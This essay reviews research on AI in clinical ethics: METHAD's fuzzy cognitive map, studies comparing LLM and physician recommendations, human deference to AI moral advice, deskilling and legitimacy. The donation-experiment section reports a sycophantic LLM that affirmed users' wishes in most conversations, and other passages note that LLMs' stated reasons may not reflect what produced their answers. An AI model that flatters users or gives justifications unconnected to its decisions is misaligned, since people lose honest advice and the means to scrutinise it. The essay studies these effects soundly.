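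METHAD uses only the first three principles. Its designers left out justice because health systems disagree about what makes a distribution fair, so METHAD cannot weigh one patient's claim against another's, which the kidney rules had to do.

The user answers up to 20 questions, ideally with the patient. Some ask how much the treatment could lengthen or improve the patient's life, what harm it could do and how likely each effect is. Others ask whether the patient can make the decision, whether an advance directive fits the situation and how well any surrogate knows the patient's wishes. A slider records whether the patient cares more about living longer or living better.

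These answers enter a fuzzy cognitive map, a network of points (nodes) joined by weighted links. METHAD has 21 nodes and 54 links. Each node stands for something a person can name, such as the patient's capacity to decide or the principle of autonomy. For each node, the program multiplies every incoming value by the weight of its link, adds up the results and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. It repeats this until the numbers settle. The value of the final node is the recommendation, and a higher number favours treatment more strongly.

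A simplified version of the transfusion case, with invented weights, shows how this works.

| What reaches the final node | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected benefit | 0.9 | +3 | +2.7 |
| Expected harm | 0.1 | −2 | −0.2 |
| Competent refusal | 0.95 | −6 | −5.7 |

A common formula for converting a total *s* into a number between 0 and 1 is 1/(1 + e^−s). Benefit and harm reach the final node first, and their total of 2.5 gives an output of 0.92, a strong recommendation to transfuse. The refusal arrives a step later because the patient's capacity has to pass through the autonomy node. The total then drops to −3.2 and the output to 0.04. When Meier and colleagues ran a similar case through METHAD itself, the output also rose sharply at first and then fell to a recommendation against treatment.

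Now suppose the doctor doubts that the patient understands her situation and rates her "marginally capable", which cuts the value of her refusal to 0.3. The total becomes 0.7 and the output 0.67, so the program recommends transfusing her against her will. The doctor's judgement, entered by choosing an item from a menu, decided the outcome. Doctors normally declare a patient either capable or not, and Meier and colleagues describe their four levels of capacity as experimental.

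METHAD's actual weights come from training. The designers labelled 69 cases from published collections with the solutions given there. Where a source gave none, they decided what an ethics committee would most likely have said. A genetic algorithm started with random sets of weights, kept the sets whose outputs came closest to the labels, combined them, made a few random changes and repeated this. METHAD therefore learned to predict committees' decisions, and the number it produces is advice only in the sense that someone may choose to act on it.

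At first METHAD did badly on refusals by competent patients, like this one. Its outputs were 0.3 to 0.6 too high, because in most of the training cases patients had wanted the treatments that would help them. The designers added variations in which the patient's choice decides the case. In the published results, METHAD's advice matched the ethicists' on 92% of its training cases and 75% of unseen ones. Agreement on unseen cases was 92% for refusals of treatment but 60% for futile treatment, though the collection held only eleven refusal cases and nine futile-treatment cases.

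Even the overall figure is rough, because any value of 0.5 or higher counted as approval. An output of 0.55 therefore counted as a match for a label of 1.0, while an output of 0.45 did not match a label of 0.6, although those two values are closer.

### What changes with an LLM

Meier (2026), in *Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas*, compares METHAD with chatbots such as ChatGPT.

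| | METHAD | LLM chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Up to 20 numerical values | A description in words |
| Output | A number between 0 and 1 | A written answer |
| Recommendation | Always definite | Sometimes only a list of arguments |
| Openness to inspection | People can read the meaning of every node and the weight of every link | The answer comes with reasons, which may not be what produced it |

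Users can tell a chatbot facts that a form leaves out. For example, a nurse can say she suspects that relatives are pressing the patient to refuse treatment, but METHAD's questions have no obvious place for this. METHAD's numerical output can also mislead, because an output of 0.97 signals strong approval but could be misread as a 97% chance that the treatment is right.

Meier's main example of a chatbot's mistakes is ChatGPT's 2023 answer to Rahimzadeh and colleagues, who asked about a woman in labour refusing a caesarean that doctors think she and her baby need. ChatGPT wrote a paragraph on each of the four principles but recommended nothing. Meier found that it repeatedly confused what the woman wanted with what was medically advisable. It also implied that overriding her would be ethically the same whether her refusal endangered only herself or the baby as well. In his view, only the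 danger to the baby could justify overriding her. Many people would reject even that, but an adviser that misses the difference cannot help anyone think about it. METHAD was also weak at first on refusals by competent patients, though it works in a completely different way.

Newer LLMs are much more likely to make a recommendation. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, gave LLMs clinical dilemmas with two possible recommendations and no instruction except to advise as an experienced physician. The models could decline, but about 99% of responses chose one of the two.

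An LLM's stated reasons may not have produced its answer, and how much this matters depends on what people use them for. A committee can judge an argument on its merits wherever it came from. But the stated reasons are a poor guide to what the LLM will advise for the next patient. METHAD's weights are a better guide to that, but they don't give a family reasons it can dispute. Meier would like a tool that offers both a definite judgement and a written justification. For now, he thinks both types of system suit teaching, and that people should make the real decisions.

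### How much the answer depends on the LLM

A doctor who consults a chatbot usually consults only one. In *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) tested whether different models give different advice on the same dilemma. They wrote 60 short dilemmas, each ending in a yes-or-no question about a proposed action, and posed each one three times to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model.

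Llama approved the proposed action 16.7% of the time, and the others between 38.9% and 44.4%. Pairs of LLMs gave the same answer 79% of the time on average. Because every model answered "no" more often than "yes", they would have agreed about 54% of the time by chance. Kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.55.

The five LLMs disagreed in 27 of the 59 cases that all of them answered. Only Llama's answer differed in 13 of these, and the four larger models disagreed among themselves in the other 14, about a quarter of the 59. Each LLM gave the same answer all three times in 85% to 100% of cases, so a doctor who checked a recommendation by asking the same chatbot again would usually get false reassurance.

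The LLMs also sometimes gave the same answer for different reasons. The researchers examined seven cases in which all five LLMs had answered no, and in two of them the main justifications differed materially.

The dilemmas had a median length of 18 words, and only 20 of the 60 concerned clinical practice; the rest covered research, public health and technology. In *Alignment of Large Language Models in Solving Medical Ethical Dilemmas*, Sorin, Glicksberg and colleagues also found inconsistencies when they gave 14 LLMs five medical versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can sacrifice one person to save several. Variation shows that the choice of LLM matters, but it doesn't establish which LLM is right, and Mitsuyama and colleagues deliberately set no correct answers.

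### Agreement with doctors

One way to look for errors is to compare LLMs with clinicians. For *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* (2025), Mugu, Carr and colleagues wrote 44 yes-or-no cases about patient autonomy, including consent, confidentiality and refusal of treatment. They had five physicians answer the cases and used the majority view as the standard for judging the answers of ChatGPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5.

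The LLMs matched the physicians in 27, 26 and 22 cases respectively. Gemini's agreement with the physicians was no better than chance (kappa 0). The physicians largely agreed with one another (0.77), and so did the LLMs (0.73). The LLMs seem to have shared a leaning that the physicians lacked, so a second chatbot's agreement is weak evidence that the first was right.

The researchers then revised their prompts until they could not reduce the disagreements any further. The matches rose to between 38 and 40 out of 44, with kappas of 0.73 to 0.82. They revised the prompts and measured the improvement on the same 44 cases, so these figures probably overstate how well the prompts would work on new cases.

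One of their examples also shows how revising a question can add the moral point it was missing. Rachel, aged nine, breaks her elbow at school and needs surgery that is not urgent. Gemini first answered that the surgeon could proceed, because the operation was in her interest. The researchers then had ChatGPT refine the question to whether the surgeon had "the necessary consent and authority", and Gemini answered no, because a guardian had to consent. A doctor who had overlooked consent would probably not have asked the second question.

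### When the experts disagree

The physicians in Mugu and colleagues' study agreed often enough for their majority view to be a reasonable standard. Chandak and colleagues chose cases on which reasonable doctors might disagree, such as a decision about whether to hold a psychiatric patient in hospital involuntarily. They used LLMs to draft the cases, and physicians rejected 60 of the 110 drafts they reviewed. Each of the remaining 50 offered two medically reasonable recommendations, and choosing either meant giving up something of value. Twenty-five US physicians answered every case once, and 12 LLMs answered every case ten times.

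The physicians split about 18 to 7 in the median case. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of them chose the same option. The typical LLM gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the cases, and its answers were no more likely to vary in cases that divided the physicians.

If a physician panel split 18 to 7 on each case, an LLM that always sided with the majority would score 100% for agreement with experts, while a physician picked at random from the panel would score 72%. The LLM would look like the better ethicist, and the seven dissenters would count as mistaken even though both options were reasonable.

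A system's agreement with experts is informative when nearly all of them agree for good reasons. If a system recommends forcing a transfusion on a competent adult, for example, something is wrong with it. When experts are divided, agreement shows only which group's view the system's recommendation matches. METHAD's 75% agreement is therefore hard to interpret, because it may have made a mistake in some of the remaining cases, while in others a different group of ethicists might have agreed with it.

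Experts can also agree and still be wrong. If the 1960s dialysis committee did favour men with families, as reporters suggested, a program trained on its choices could have reproduced them almost perfectly, including the bias.

Chandak and colleagues therefore also compared the values behind the choices. They marked each option +1 for every principle it promoted, −1 for every principle it violated and 0 otherwise, then subtracted one option's marks from the other's. If holding the patient violates autonomy and discharge promotes it, the difference for autonomy is −2. A statistical model then found the weights *w* that best explained each decision-maker's choices:

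log-odds of choosing the first option = *w*₁ × autonomy difference + *w*₂ × beneficence difference + *w*₃ × non-maleficence difference + *w*₄ × justice difference

Someone who consistently chooses the option that respects the patient's wishes, regardless of its drawbacks, gets a large weight for autonomy. The researchers converted the weights into shares that add up to 100%.

Autonomy's share was 43.7% for the physicians as a group, but between 6.1% and 12.8% for GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. The overall priorities of these four LLMs were further from the group's than those of 95% of individual physicians. The other eight LLMs fell within the physicians' range. The LLMs differed from one another about as much as the physicians did.

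The exact shares are uncertain. When other physicians marked the options again, pairs of them agreed on only 59% of the marks on average. With the new marks, only half the LLMs kept the same top priority, but GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro were still the furthest from the physicians. The finding that LLMs rarely vary does not depend on the marks.

### One defensible answer for everyone

It may seem unfair to criticise an LLM for being consistent, because each physician answered only once and might have been just as consistent if asked ten times. Chandak and colleagues compare most of the LLMs to an opinionated physician, and many physicians working in hospitals fit that description.

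The difference is how many patients one opinion reaches. Suppose 100 patients face a dilemma that divides a hospital's doctors 18 to 7, and each patient sees one doctor. About 72 would hear one recommendation and 28 the other. If every doctor passed on the same LLM's answer, all 100 would hear the same recommendation. Either recommendation would be defensible, but the hospital would no longer offer an alternative that more than a quarter of its doctors think is better.

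The existing variety in recommendations is arguably unfair, because similar patients can hear different advice depending on who is on duty. Chandak and colleagues cite research in which physicians' beliefs explained regional differences in US health spending better than patients' preferences did. Much of the variety therefore probably reflects doctors' values rather than their patients'.

This is a good argument against leaving the matter to chance, but it doesn't support giving everyone the same answer. If two treatments are reasonable and the choice depends on what someone values, recommendations should vary with the patient. Disagreement among doctors also gives patients some protection. They can ask for a second opinion, and a colleague can object when the team discusses the case. If everyone has consulted the same LLM, the second opinion may repeat the first.

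The LLMs' written answers partly address this worry. They usually mentioned values on both sides before recommending one side, though they tended to give more space to the side they chose. A doctor who reads the whole answer will therefore see some of the case against the recommendation. That is useful, but it is no substitute for a colleague who believes the opposing case and can argue for it in a meeting.

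A hospital could consult several LLMs with different priorities. Chandak and colleagues consider this but point out that somebody would have to decide which models to include and how to count their votes, which would still involve choosing between values. It would probably be better to show a committee where the models' answers differ than to settle the case by majority vote. Another idea is to adapt an LLM to each patient's values, but the evidence so far suggests that LLMs are hard to steer this way.

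### Reasons for and against, before and after ChatGPT

Benzinger and colleagues collected the published reasons for and against using AI in clinical ethics. They searched in September 2022, two months before the release of ChatGPT, so most of the debate they describe concerns METHAD and systems for predicting patients' wishes. Of the 44 publications they found, 20 were commentaries and only one reported empirical research.

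Supporters hoped that AI would bring ethics support to small hospitals and family doctors who have none, ease the strain on relatives and staff, save money and make decisions more transparent and less biased. Some thought it would sharpen people's moral thinking. Critics replied that nobody could reduce moral deliberation to equations, and that a program would lack empathy and miss context. They also warned that a system that performed well on average could fail in an individual case or repeat the biases in its training data. Staff who relied on it might never develop the sensitivity that comes from working through hard cases.

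LLMs have greatly strengthened the argument about access, since anyone with a phone can now describe a case to one. But they also pose a danger that METHAD never did in practice. Klugman fears that clinicians will use chatbots to bypass the ethics service, and notes that an algorithm's answer is easier to ignore than an ethicist's note in the medical record. Benjamin Krohmal, who directs a hospital ethics centre in Washington, adds that typing a patient's details into a public chatbot shares them with another company.

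The complaint about equations applies more to METHAD than to LLMs, which can take in a whole case history, but it is still uncertain whether LLMs handle context well. Mount Sinai, the New York hospital group, says its researchers found that small changes to familiar ethics cases exposed blind spots in LLMs. The larger tests also supply all the facts in advance. Krohmal says that talking to the patient, the family and the staff very often resolves a disagreement that seemed entrenched, or reveals a fact that changes the answer. In Chandak and colleagues' cases, nobody could consult anyone, and the researchers had written the patient's or surrogate's wishes into the text.

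Benzinger and colleagues were surprised to find so little in the literature on justice, on explaining a system's output and on human interaction with such systems. Explanation has become more pressing because an LLM produces fluent reasons that may not have influenced its answer. Researchers have begun to study how people interact with these systems, for example in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, but whether clinicians follow such advice is a separate question from whether it is good.

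As noted in the review, ethicists have never agreed on how to measure the quality of human ethics support, so nobody can say how much better or worse a machine's advice is than a human's. Researchers have used substitutes: ethicists' verdicts for METHAD, the majority view of five physicians, the spread of opinion among 25, or the LLMs' agreement with one another. None of these shows whether the advice helped a patient, family or ward team deal with a real case.

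## Deference to machine conclusions

Advice can displace people's judgement only if they follow it, and they may do so after a lot of thought or none. Suppose an AI system recommends that a hospital stop treating an unconscious patient, and four members of the hospital's clinical ethics committee vote to stop.

Anna read the system's argument that more surgery would prolong the patient's dying without bringing back anything he had valued. She thought it over and found it convincing, and she would still find it convincing if she learned that the system was usually wrong. Ben relied on the system only for its factual estimate that one in fifty such patients wakes up, and decided for himself what followed from it. Hospitals can check an estimate like that against their records.

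Carla voted to stop treating the patient because the system recommended it and its past recommendations had seemed sensible to her. This is deference, which means adopting a conclusion because a source gave it, without judging the reasons oneself. David also voted to stop because of the recommendation, but he would have questioned it if it had come from a colleague. He shows automation bias, the tendency to accept an output because a machine gave it. Unlike David, Carla has some grounds for her trust, but neither has judged whether this patient's treatment should stop.

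People often combine these attitudes. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) notes that someone can change their mind partly because a friend gave good reasons and partly because they trust the friend.

### The argument for deferring

When two sources disagree, it seems sensible to follow the more reliable one. If an AI system is more reliable about ethics than the committee it advises, the committee should therefore follow it, because every mistaken refusal harms a patient. Landes and colleagues cite several writers who argue this way for handing moral decisions to morally superior agents.

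Many philosophers nevertheless find something wrong with relying on moral testimony, which means accepting that an act is right or wrong because someone said so. Landes and colleagues give the example of a person who believes that eating meat is immoral solely because a friend, a priest or an ethics professor says it is. The belief may be true, but the person doesn't understand why.

The philosopher Alison Hills argues that such a person lacks moral understanding. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can explain the reason, apply it to a new case and recognise when a change in the facts means it no longer applies. Suppose the patient's daughter asks the committee to wait two days until she can fly home. Anna can work out whether her reasons for stopping still hold, while Carla can only consult the system again.

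The philosopher Sarah McGrath treats it as a puzzle that deferring to others on moral questions seems odd. People readily accept a stranger's word on when a train leaves. If there are moral truths, and some people know them better than others, it is hard to say why people shouldn't accept a stranger's word about them too. The reason may be that people have no independent way to check who is reliable about ethics.

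David Enoch defends moral deference by appealing to the interests of those who bear the risk. If a doctor has good evidence that a colleague judges such cases better but still insists on acting on her own view, she risks the patient's interests for the sake of her own understanding. This is a strong reply to Hills when one person must act at once. It has less force for a clinical ethics committee, which mainly gives advice that a doctor and a family can question. Enoch's argument also depends on good evidence that the adviser is more reliable.

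### The missing measure

People can check moral advice only against their own moral judgements, whereas they can check a weather forecast against the weather. The argument for deferring to an AI system depends on showing that it is more reliable than a panel of ethicists, and measuring how often it agrees with the panel could never show this. Every disagreement counts as an error by the system, even if its answer reflects something the ethicists missed.

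Landes and colleagues cite a study by Dillion and colleagues in which people rated an LLM's moral advice as more moral, thoughtful and correct than an expert's. The raters' approval doesn't establish that the advice was right, because they may share the LLM's mistakes.

Good results on clear cases, such as a competent adult's refusal of a transfusion, are some evidence that an AI system's conclusions are reliable. But committees mostly need help with hard cases, where that reliability may not carry over.

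A committee could also keep a record of its disagreements with the system. If members often came to agree with the system after further discussion, for reasons they could state, they would have grounds to take its next objection seriously. To build this record, they would have to keep judging cases themselves.

### How a better tool can make a committee worse

Suppose that someone did solve the measurement problem. Deferring to the more reliable source could still be a mistake for a group, as an example with eleven committee members shows. It assumes that each case has a right answer, that each member finds it 65% of the time, and that members make their mistakes independently of one another. The committee decides by majority, so at least six members must be right. The chance of that is the sum, for *k* from 6 to 11, of

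C(11, *k*) × 0.65^*k* × 0.35^(11−*k*)

where C(11, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* members out of eleven. The total is about 0.85. The committee does much better than its members because it goes wrong only when six or more of them err on the same case.

If the committee has an AI tool that is right 80% of the time, each member would do better alone by following it, since a member's own judgement is right only 65% of the time. But if all eleven follow it, the committee is right only when the tool is, so its reliability falls from 85% to 80%.

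The effect does not require all eleven members to defer to the tool. The next table assumes that the tool's mistakes are independent of those made by members who still judge for themselves.

| Members who follow the tool | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| None | 85% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 4 | 84% |
| 6 or more | 80% |

A little deference to the tool helps because it gives extra weight to the more reliable source. But if six of the eleven members follow the tool, its conclusion wins the majority vote however the other five vote. The committee might not notice, because members who privately follow the tool look the same as members who reach the same conclusion independently.

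The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Two members who were each right 65% of the time and erred independently would agree on only about 55% of yes-or-no questions. Colleagues who trained together probably agree more often than that, so they are either right more than 65% of the time or inclined to make the same mistakes. If shared reasoning led all eleven to the same answer in a quarter of cases, and that answer was right 65% of the time, the majority's reliability would drop to 80%, the same as the tool's. If this happened in more than a quarter of cases, they would do better to follow the tool.

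The percentages also mean nothing where there is no single right answer, as in the dilemmas with two reasonable options that Chandak and colleagues wrote. The example shows that even if a tool is better than each committee member, that is not enough to justify all of them deferring to it, though it does not show that committees should ignore a good tool.

### Whether people respond to the reasons

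Researchers can tell deference from persuasion by removing the reasons for advice and testing whether it influences people less. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) reports such a test, an online experiment with 1,269 people in May 2023. Participants read advice and then judged whether it would be right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. The advice favoured or opposed the push, came with or without an argument, and was attributed to ChatGPT or an unspecified "moral advisor".

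| Source of the advice | Approved of the push after advice in favour | Approved of the push after advice against |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, no argument | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor, with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, no argument | 78% | 19% |

The direction of the advice made a very large difference, but neither the argument nor the source made a significant one. People followed a machine no more readily than a moral advisor, which counts against automation bias as the explanation. Krügel and colleagues think that people find dilemmas unpleasant and that any advice offers an easy way out. Participants who followed ChatGPT rated its moral authority lower than those who followed the moral advisor rated the advisor's, yet they found the identical advice more plausible. This fits the idea that they accepted a conclusion and justified it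 to themselves afterwards.

Landes and colleagues studied moral advice using everyday dilemmas, because few people ever face choices like whether to push a stranger off a bridge. In one dilemma, a man has agreed to sell his old laptop to his uncle for $200, then learns he could get $300 online. In their first study, of 189 participants in the UK, those who read self-interested advice gave more self-interested answers than those who read altruistic advice, whether the advice was attributed to GPT-4o or to a philosopher with a PhD. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable, but the philosopher's advice was not more persuasive.

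In the second study, 490 people first talked to an LLM that the researchers had told to be either helpful or useless. When asked about lazy teammates, the useless version suggested daily interpretive dance and three kinds of potted plant. Participants rated it far lower than the helpful version. But when both versions then gave the same sensible-looking advice about a dilemma, they changed people's answers to a similar extent.

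The third study gave 663 people self-interested advice with good reasons, with no reasons or with absurd ones, such as that laptops can become sentient and feel underappreciated. Advice with good reasons shifted answers no more than advice that merely restated the dilemma. Absurd reasons pushed answers away from the advice by about seven points on a 100-point scale. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice "seems good enough" and defer to it if it does.

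Another explanation is that the good reasons were too obvious to add anything. Anybody can see why a person might prefer $300 to $200, so participants may have supplied the argument themselves when the LLM did not. A hospital case with an unfamiliar consideration would better test whether reasons matter.

An experiment in Moscow points towards a larger role for reasons. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at a laboratory of the Russian bank Sberbank, compared the influence of a supposed AI with that of a group. The 165 participants, including a control group that answered alone, considered 18 dilemmas. In the AI conditions, participants heard a robotic voice give an answer before they gave their own. In the group condition, they heard the unanimous answers of people secretly working for the researchers. On 12 of the dilemmas, the answer they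 heard went against what most people say.

The researchers scored how far participants' answers were from the answers they heard, so a lower score means more conformity. The average was 1.56 when the AI gave only answers, 1.23 when it added a sentence or two of philosophical justification, and 1.12 with the human group. Giving reasons therefore made the AI nearly as influential as the human group.

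The results may be compatible. People can accept normal-looking advice as "good enough" without any reasons, but may need reasons to accept a strange answer. The setting could also explain the difference, since the Moscow participants answered aloud and heard one unpopular verdict after another. A participant who accepts an odd conclusion because of one sentence about "the principle of double effect" has not necessarily weighed that reason, so experiments can show that reasons increase agreement without showing that people judged them.

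### Counterarguments and age

Committee members usually have a view before they consult anyone, so it matters whether an LLM can change it. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, tested this on 56 people aged 19 to 28 and 74 people aged 65 to 83 in Japan. Participants judged two trolley dilemmas, the bridge case and one in which pulling a switch diverts the trolley towards one person instead of five. They then watched a recording of ChatGPT arguing against their judgement, read the argument aloud and judged again.

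About a third changed sides, 32% in the switch case and 37% in the bridge case.

| | Younger adults who changed sides | Older adults who changed sides |
|---|---|---|
| Switch dilemma | 23% | 39% |
| Bridge dilemma | 32% | 41% |

The age gap in these reversals could be due to chance (p = 0.08), but older adults moved significantly further along the answer scale than younger adults in the switch case. In the bridge case, the older people who changed sides had scored lower on most of the cognitive tests than those who did not. The effects of age and unfamiliarity with LLMs are hard to separate, because 84% of the younger group had used an LLM before, compared with only 12% of the older group.

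In both dilemmas, people who had found the decision difficult were more likely to change sides. In the switch case, people who had felt unsure were also more likely to change. Trust in AI did not predict who would change, so a hospital cannot find out whether its staff will defer to a tool by asking whether they trust it. The finding about difficulty matters for ethics committees because the cases that reach them are the difficult ones.

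It is unclear how much of this influence depended on AI, or even on the arguments, because Tamura and colleagues had no group that read the same counterarguments from a person and no group that judged twice without reading any. Some participants may have changed their answers because an experimenter reminded them of their earlier ones and asked again. Others may have improved their judgement by considering a point they had overlooked, which is how deliberation should work.

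### How long the influence lasts

If people were only deferring in the moment, the effect should fade once they stop using the machine. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) instructed GPT-4o to reason either as a deontologist, following moral rules such as a ban on harming people, or as a utilitarian, favouring whatever produced the best overall results.

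In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the two LLMs and judged it again, and two weeks after that they judged all 20 alone once more.

The researchers scored concern about rules and concern about results separately, because a person can care about both. In half the dilemmas, a harmful act would bring a greater benefit, so the two concerns conflict. In the other half, the benefit doesn't outweigh the harm, so both concerns favor rejecting the act. Suppose someone rejects the harmful act in 90% of the cases where the concerns agree but only 50% of the cases where they conflict. The difference, 0.4, is that person's utilitarian score, which measures concern about results. The deontological score, which measures concern about rules, is the rejection rate in the conflict cases divided by one minus the utilitarian score,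 here 0.5 / 0.6, or 0.83.

Each LLM raised the score for its own principle and left the other roughly unchanged. Immediately after the conversations, the groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations on the deontological score and 0.98 on the utilitarian score, both large effects. Two weeks later, the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73. Only the deontological shift had faded significantly, and that score was still well above its starting point.

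Lyu and colleagues infer that people had internalised the arguments. This is plausible, since participants exchanged about 6,100 messages with the LLMs in this experiment and later judged without them. But the dilemmas were the same each time, so some people may have remembered their earlier answers. Using new dilemmas would have been a stronger test.

The second experiment, with 274 Americans, tested for political effects. After the conversations about dilemmas, participants rated 11 policies that the LLMs had not been set to discuss, including legal euthanasia and compulsory organ donation. The deontological LLM made participants more concerned with rules, and a statistical analysis linked that change to less willingness to vote for any of the 11. The utilitarian LLM had no such effect. The analysis cannot prove that the change in moral outlook caused the change in willingness to vote.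 If it did, whoever sets an AI mediator's principles could influence decisions on subjects that the mediator never raises.

### Advice that changed nothing

People can say that an act is right without giving anything up. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether advice affects what people do with money. About a quarter of the 572 participants acted as advisers. The others decided how they would divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity if they won, knowing that the researchers would carry out the winner's decision. Before deciding, each of them either discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, discussed it with another participant or received no advice.

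People rated the LLM as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. Yet they gave an average of £25.80 after talking to it, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 after talking to nobody. These differences were small enough to be due to chance. The evidence that advice had no effect was weak to moderate.

The donation experiment, which appears to contradict the others, tested a different kind of advice. Krügel, Landes and Lyu and their colleagues fixed the adviser's recommendation in advance. In the donation experiment, the LLM could adapt to the user and was sycophantic, meaning it tended to agree with them. It affirmed what the decision-maker wanted to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. When Maier and colleagues asked the same LLM directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation,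 it suggested an average of £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90.

An adviser that agrees with people is unlikely to change what they do, but AI advice can affect behaviour when it favours a particular course of action. Maier and colleagues cite an experiment by Leib and colleagues in which advice to be dishonest made people more dishonest, whether it came from a human or an AI.

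Sycophancy creates a different problem for a committee. If eleven members each describe a case to a chatbot and mention what they think, it may endorse each member's opinion in a way that sounds trustworthy. Their votes would stay independent, so the committee would avoid the fall from 85% to 80%, but members would be overconfident and less willing to listen to one another. A system that receives only the facts of the case, as in the tests by Chandak and colleagues, is given no opinion to agree with and is more likely to give everyone the same answer.

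### Belief in the machine's objectivity

People may also trust an AI mediator because they misunderstand it. The political philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised this objection to the Habermas Machine in a May 2025 letter to *Science*. According to MINT Lab's summary, *Letter in Science (2025)*, they argue that participants may trust the system because they believe it is objective and misunderstand its design choices, such as how it ranks statements and how its developers tuned the models. They call for research into how such beliefs affect the outcome.

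The objection fits what is known about the system. Its developers chose an election rule that can favour most members' first choice over a statement that nobody strongly dislikes. A participant who believes that a neutral machine simply found the common ground will not think to ask about that rule, though the same participant might well ask whether a human mediator was taking sides.

Evidence on whether people see machines as objective is mixed. *For Me or Against Me* reports an experiment in which people thought an AI assistant made fairer decisions than a human research assistant. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, people rated a conversation partner as less neutral when it was labelled as AI than when it was labelled as human. But among those who saw the AI label, people with more faith in machines thought their partner more neutral and changed their beliefs more.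 The mistake that Cohen and Kugelberg describe may therefore affect some participants strongly even if the average person is suspicious of AI.

In their 2026 paper, the system's designers, Tessler and colleagues, do not mention the letter. They start from the opposite worry, that people will distrust an algorithm even when it works well. To overcome this distrust, they propose explaining clearly how the system works and emphasising that it accords with democratic principles.

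The designers also suggested letting participants correct the system's predictions of their views, which would help with Cohen and Kugelberg's concern. An explanation written to build confidence might make the problem worse, for the reason Holm and Ploug gave about doctors who mention only the reassuring facts. Researchers could test the objection by telling half the participants how the election rule works and which statement a different rule would have chosen. If those participants endorsed the winning statement much less than the others did, some of the original endorsement would have depended on the misunderstanding.

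### Moral deskilling

Deferring to machines might leave people less able to make moral judgements later, even if it gave good results at first. The philosopher Shannon Vallor calls this moral deskilling and compares it to craftsmen losing their skills when machines took over their work. She treats moral judgement as a skill that people acquire by dealing with many particular situations, making mistakes and learning from them. If machines handle those situations instead, people get less practice, and the skill fades or never develops. Vallor does not think this is inevitable, since technology could also give people more practice.

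New members of an ethics committee learn by proposing an answer and hearing an experienced colleague explain what it leaves out. If a system drafts the analysis of every case, the experienced members may keep their skill for years while the new ones never acquire it. Even a perfectly reliable record would not reveal this loss, which would become obvious only when the experienced members retired or the system made a bad mistake that nobody caught.

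The argument is plausible, but researchers have measured very little of what it predicts. The experiments on AI advice recorded which answers people gave, not how well they reasoned. The longest follow-up lasted two weeks, and deskilling would probably take years. Tamura and colleagues suggest that some older participants used ChatGPT to spare themselves mental effort, but a single session cannot show whether that weakens judgement.

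Deskilling is also hard to study without an agreed measure of moral reliability, but researchers could measure parts of the skill. They could ask committee members to analyse unfamiliar cases without AI, repeat this after a year or two, and compare committees that use an AI system with committees that do not. They could count the relevant considerations each member raises unprompted and check whether members notice when a case description omits an important fact. People who disagree about the right decision can still agree that a member should ask whether anyone has consented to a child's operation.

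## Legitimacy

However well people judge, some will disagree with the decision and still have to live with it. For example, each of the kidney designs would have made some patients wait longer than they would have under another design. A decision is legitimate if its standing gives such people reason to accept it despite their disagreement.

Legitimacy is distinct from correctness, popularity and legality. If a jury acquits a guilty man after a fair trial, the verdict is wrong but legitimate, and the police must still let him go. If a surgeon removes a tumour from a competent patient who has refused the operation, she may be right that he needed it, but her decision is not legitimate because the choice was his. Most residents of a town may like a plan that the mayor imposed without consulting anyone, but their approval gives the others no reason to go along with it. Laws can also be valid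 without being legitimate, as when parliaments legislated about women for centuries without letting them vote.

### Fair procedures and good results

On procedural views, a fair process makes a decision legitimate. The losers had the same chance to speak and vote as the winners, so they can accept the result without changing their minds about the issue. But a coin toss also treats everyone equally, and hardly anyone would accept using one to choose the rules for allocating kidneys.

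On epistemic views, a process confers legitimacy if it tends to produce good decisions. This explains what is wrong with the coin, but it seems to give power to whoever judges best, including the surgeon. Oddly, it also implies that a reliable enough AI system could make legitimate decisions for people who had no say in them and could not understand them. Nobody can yet show that a system is that reliable about moral questions, so even epistemic views give machine decisions little support.

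Deliberative democrats combine the two views. The political theorist Hélène Landemore explains in *Can AI bring deliberative democracy to the masses?* that, on their view, laws deserve obedience only to the extent that free and equal people have produced them by reasoning together in public, with nobody left out. This process respects people's ability to understand the reasons for the rules they live under. Many deliberative democrats also expect it to produce better laws, because it pools what people know.

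### Six democratic values

Lazar and Manuali use a longer list of values to assess what LLMs might do for democracy. They think the first three values in the table matter for their own sake and the others matter for their effects.

| Value | What it means | Their worry about LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | Everyone has an equal say in controlling political power | A summary may amplify some voices over others |
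| Authorisation | Those in power act for the people and answer to them | Officials may act on a summary with missing or invented details |
| Participation | Taking part in politics is one element of a good life | Nobody develops civic virtue by leaving politics to an AI agent |
| Conciliation | People with opposed interests live together because losers have reason to accept defeat | Losers cannot check how an LLM reached the result |
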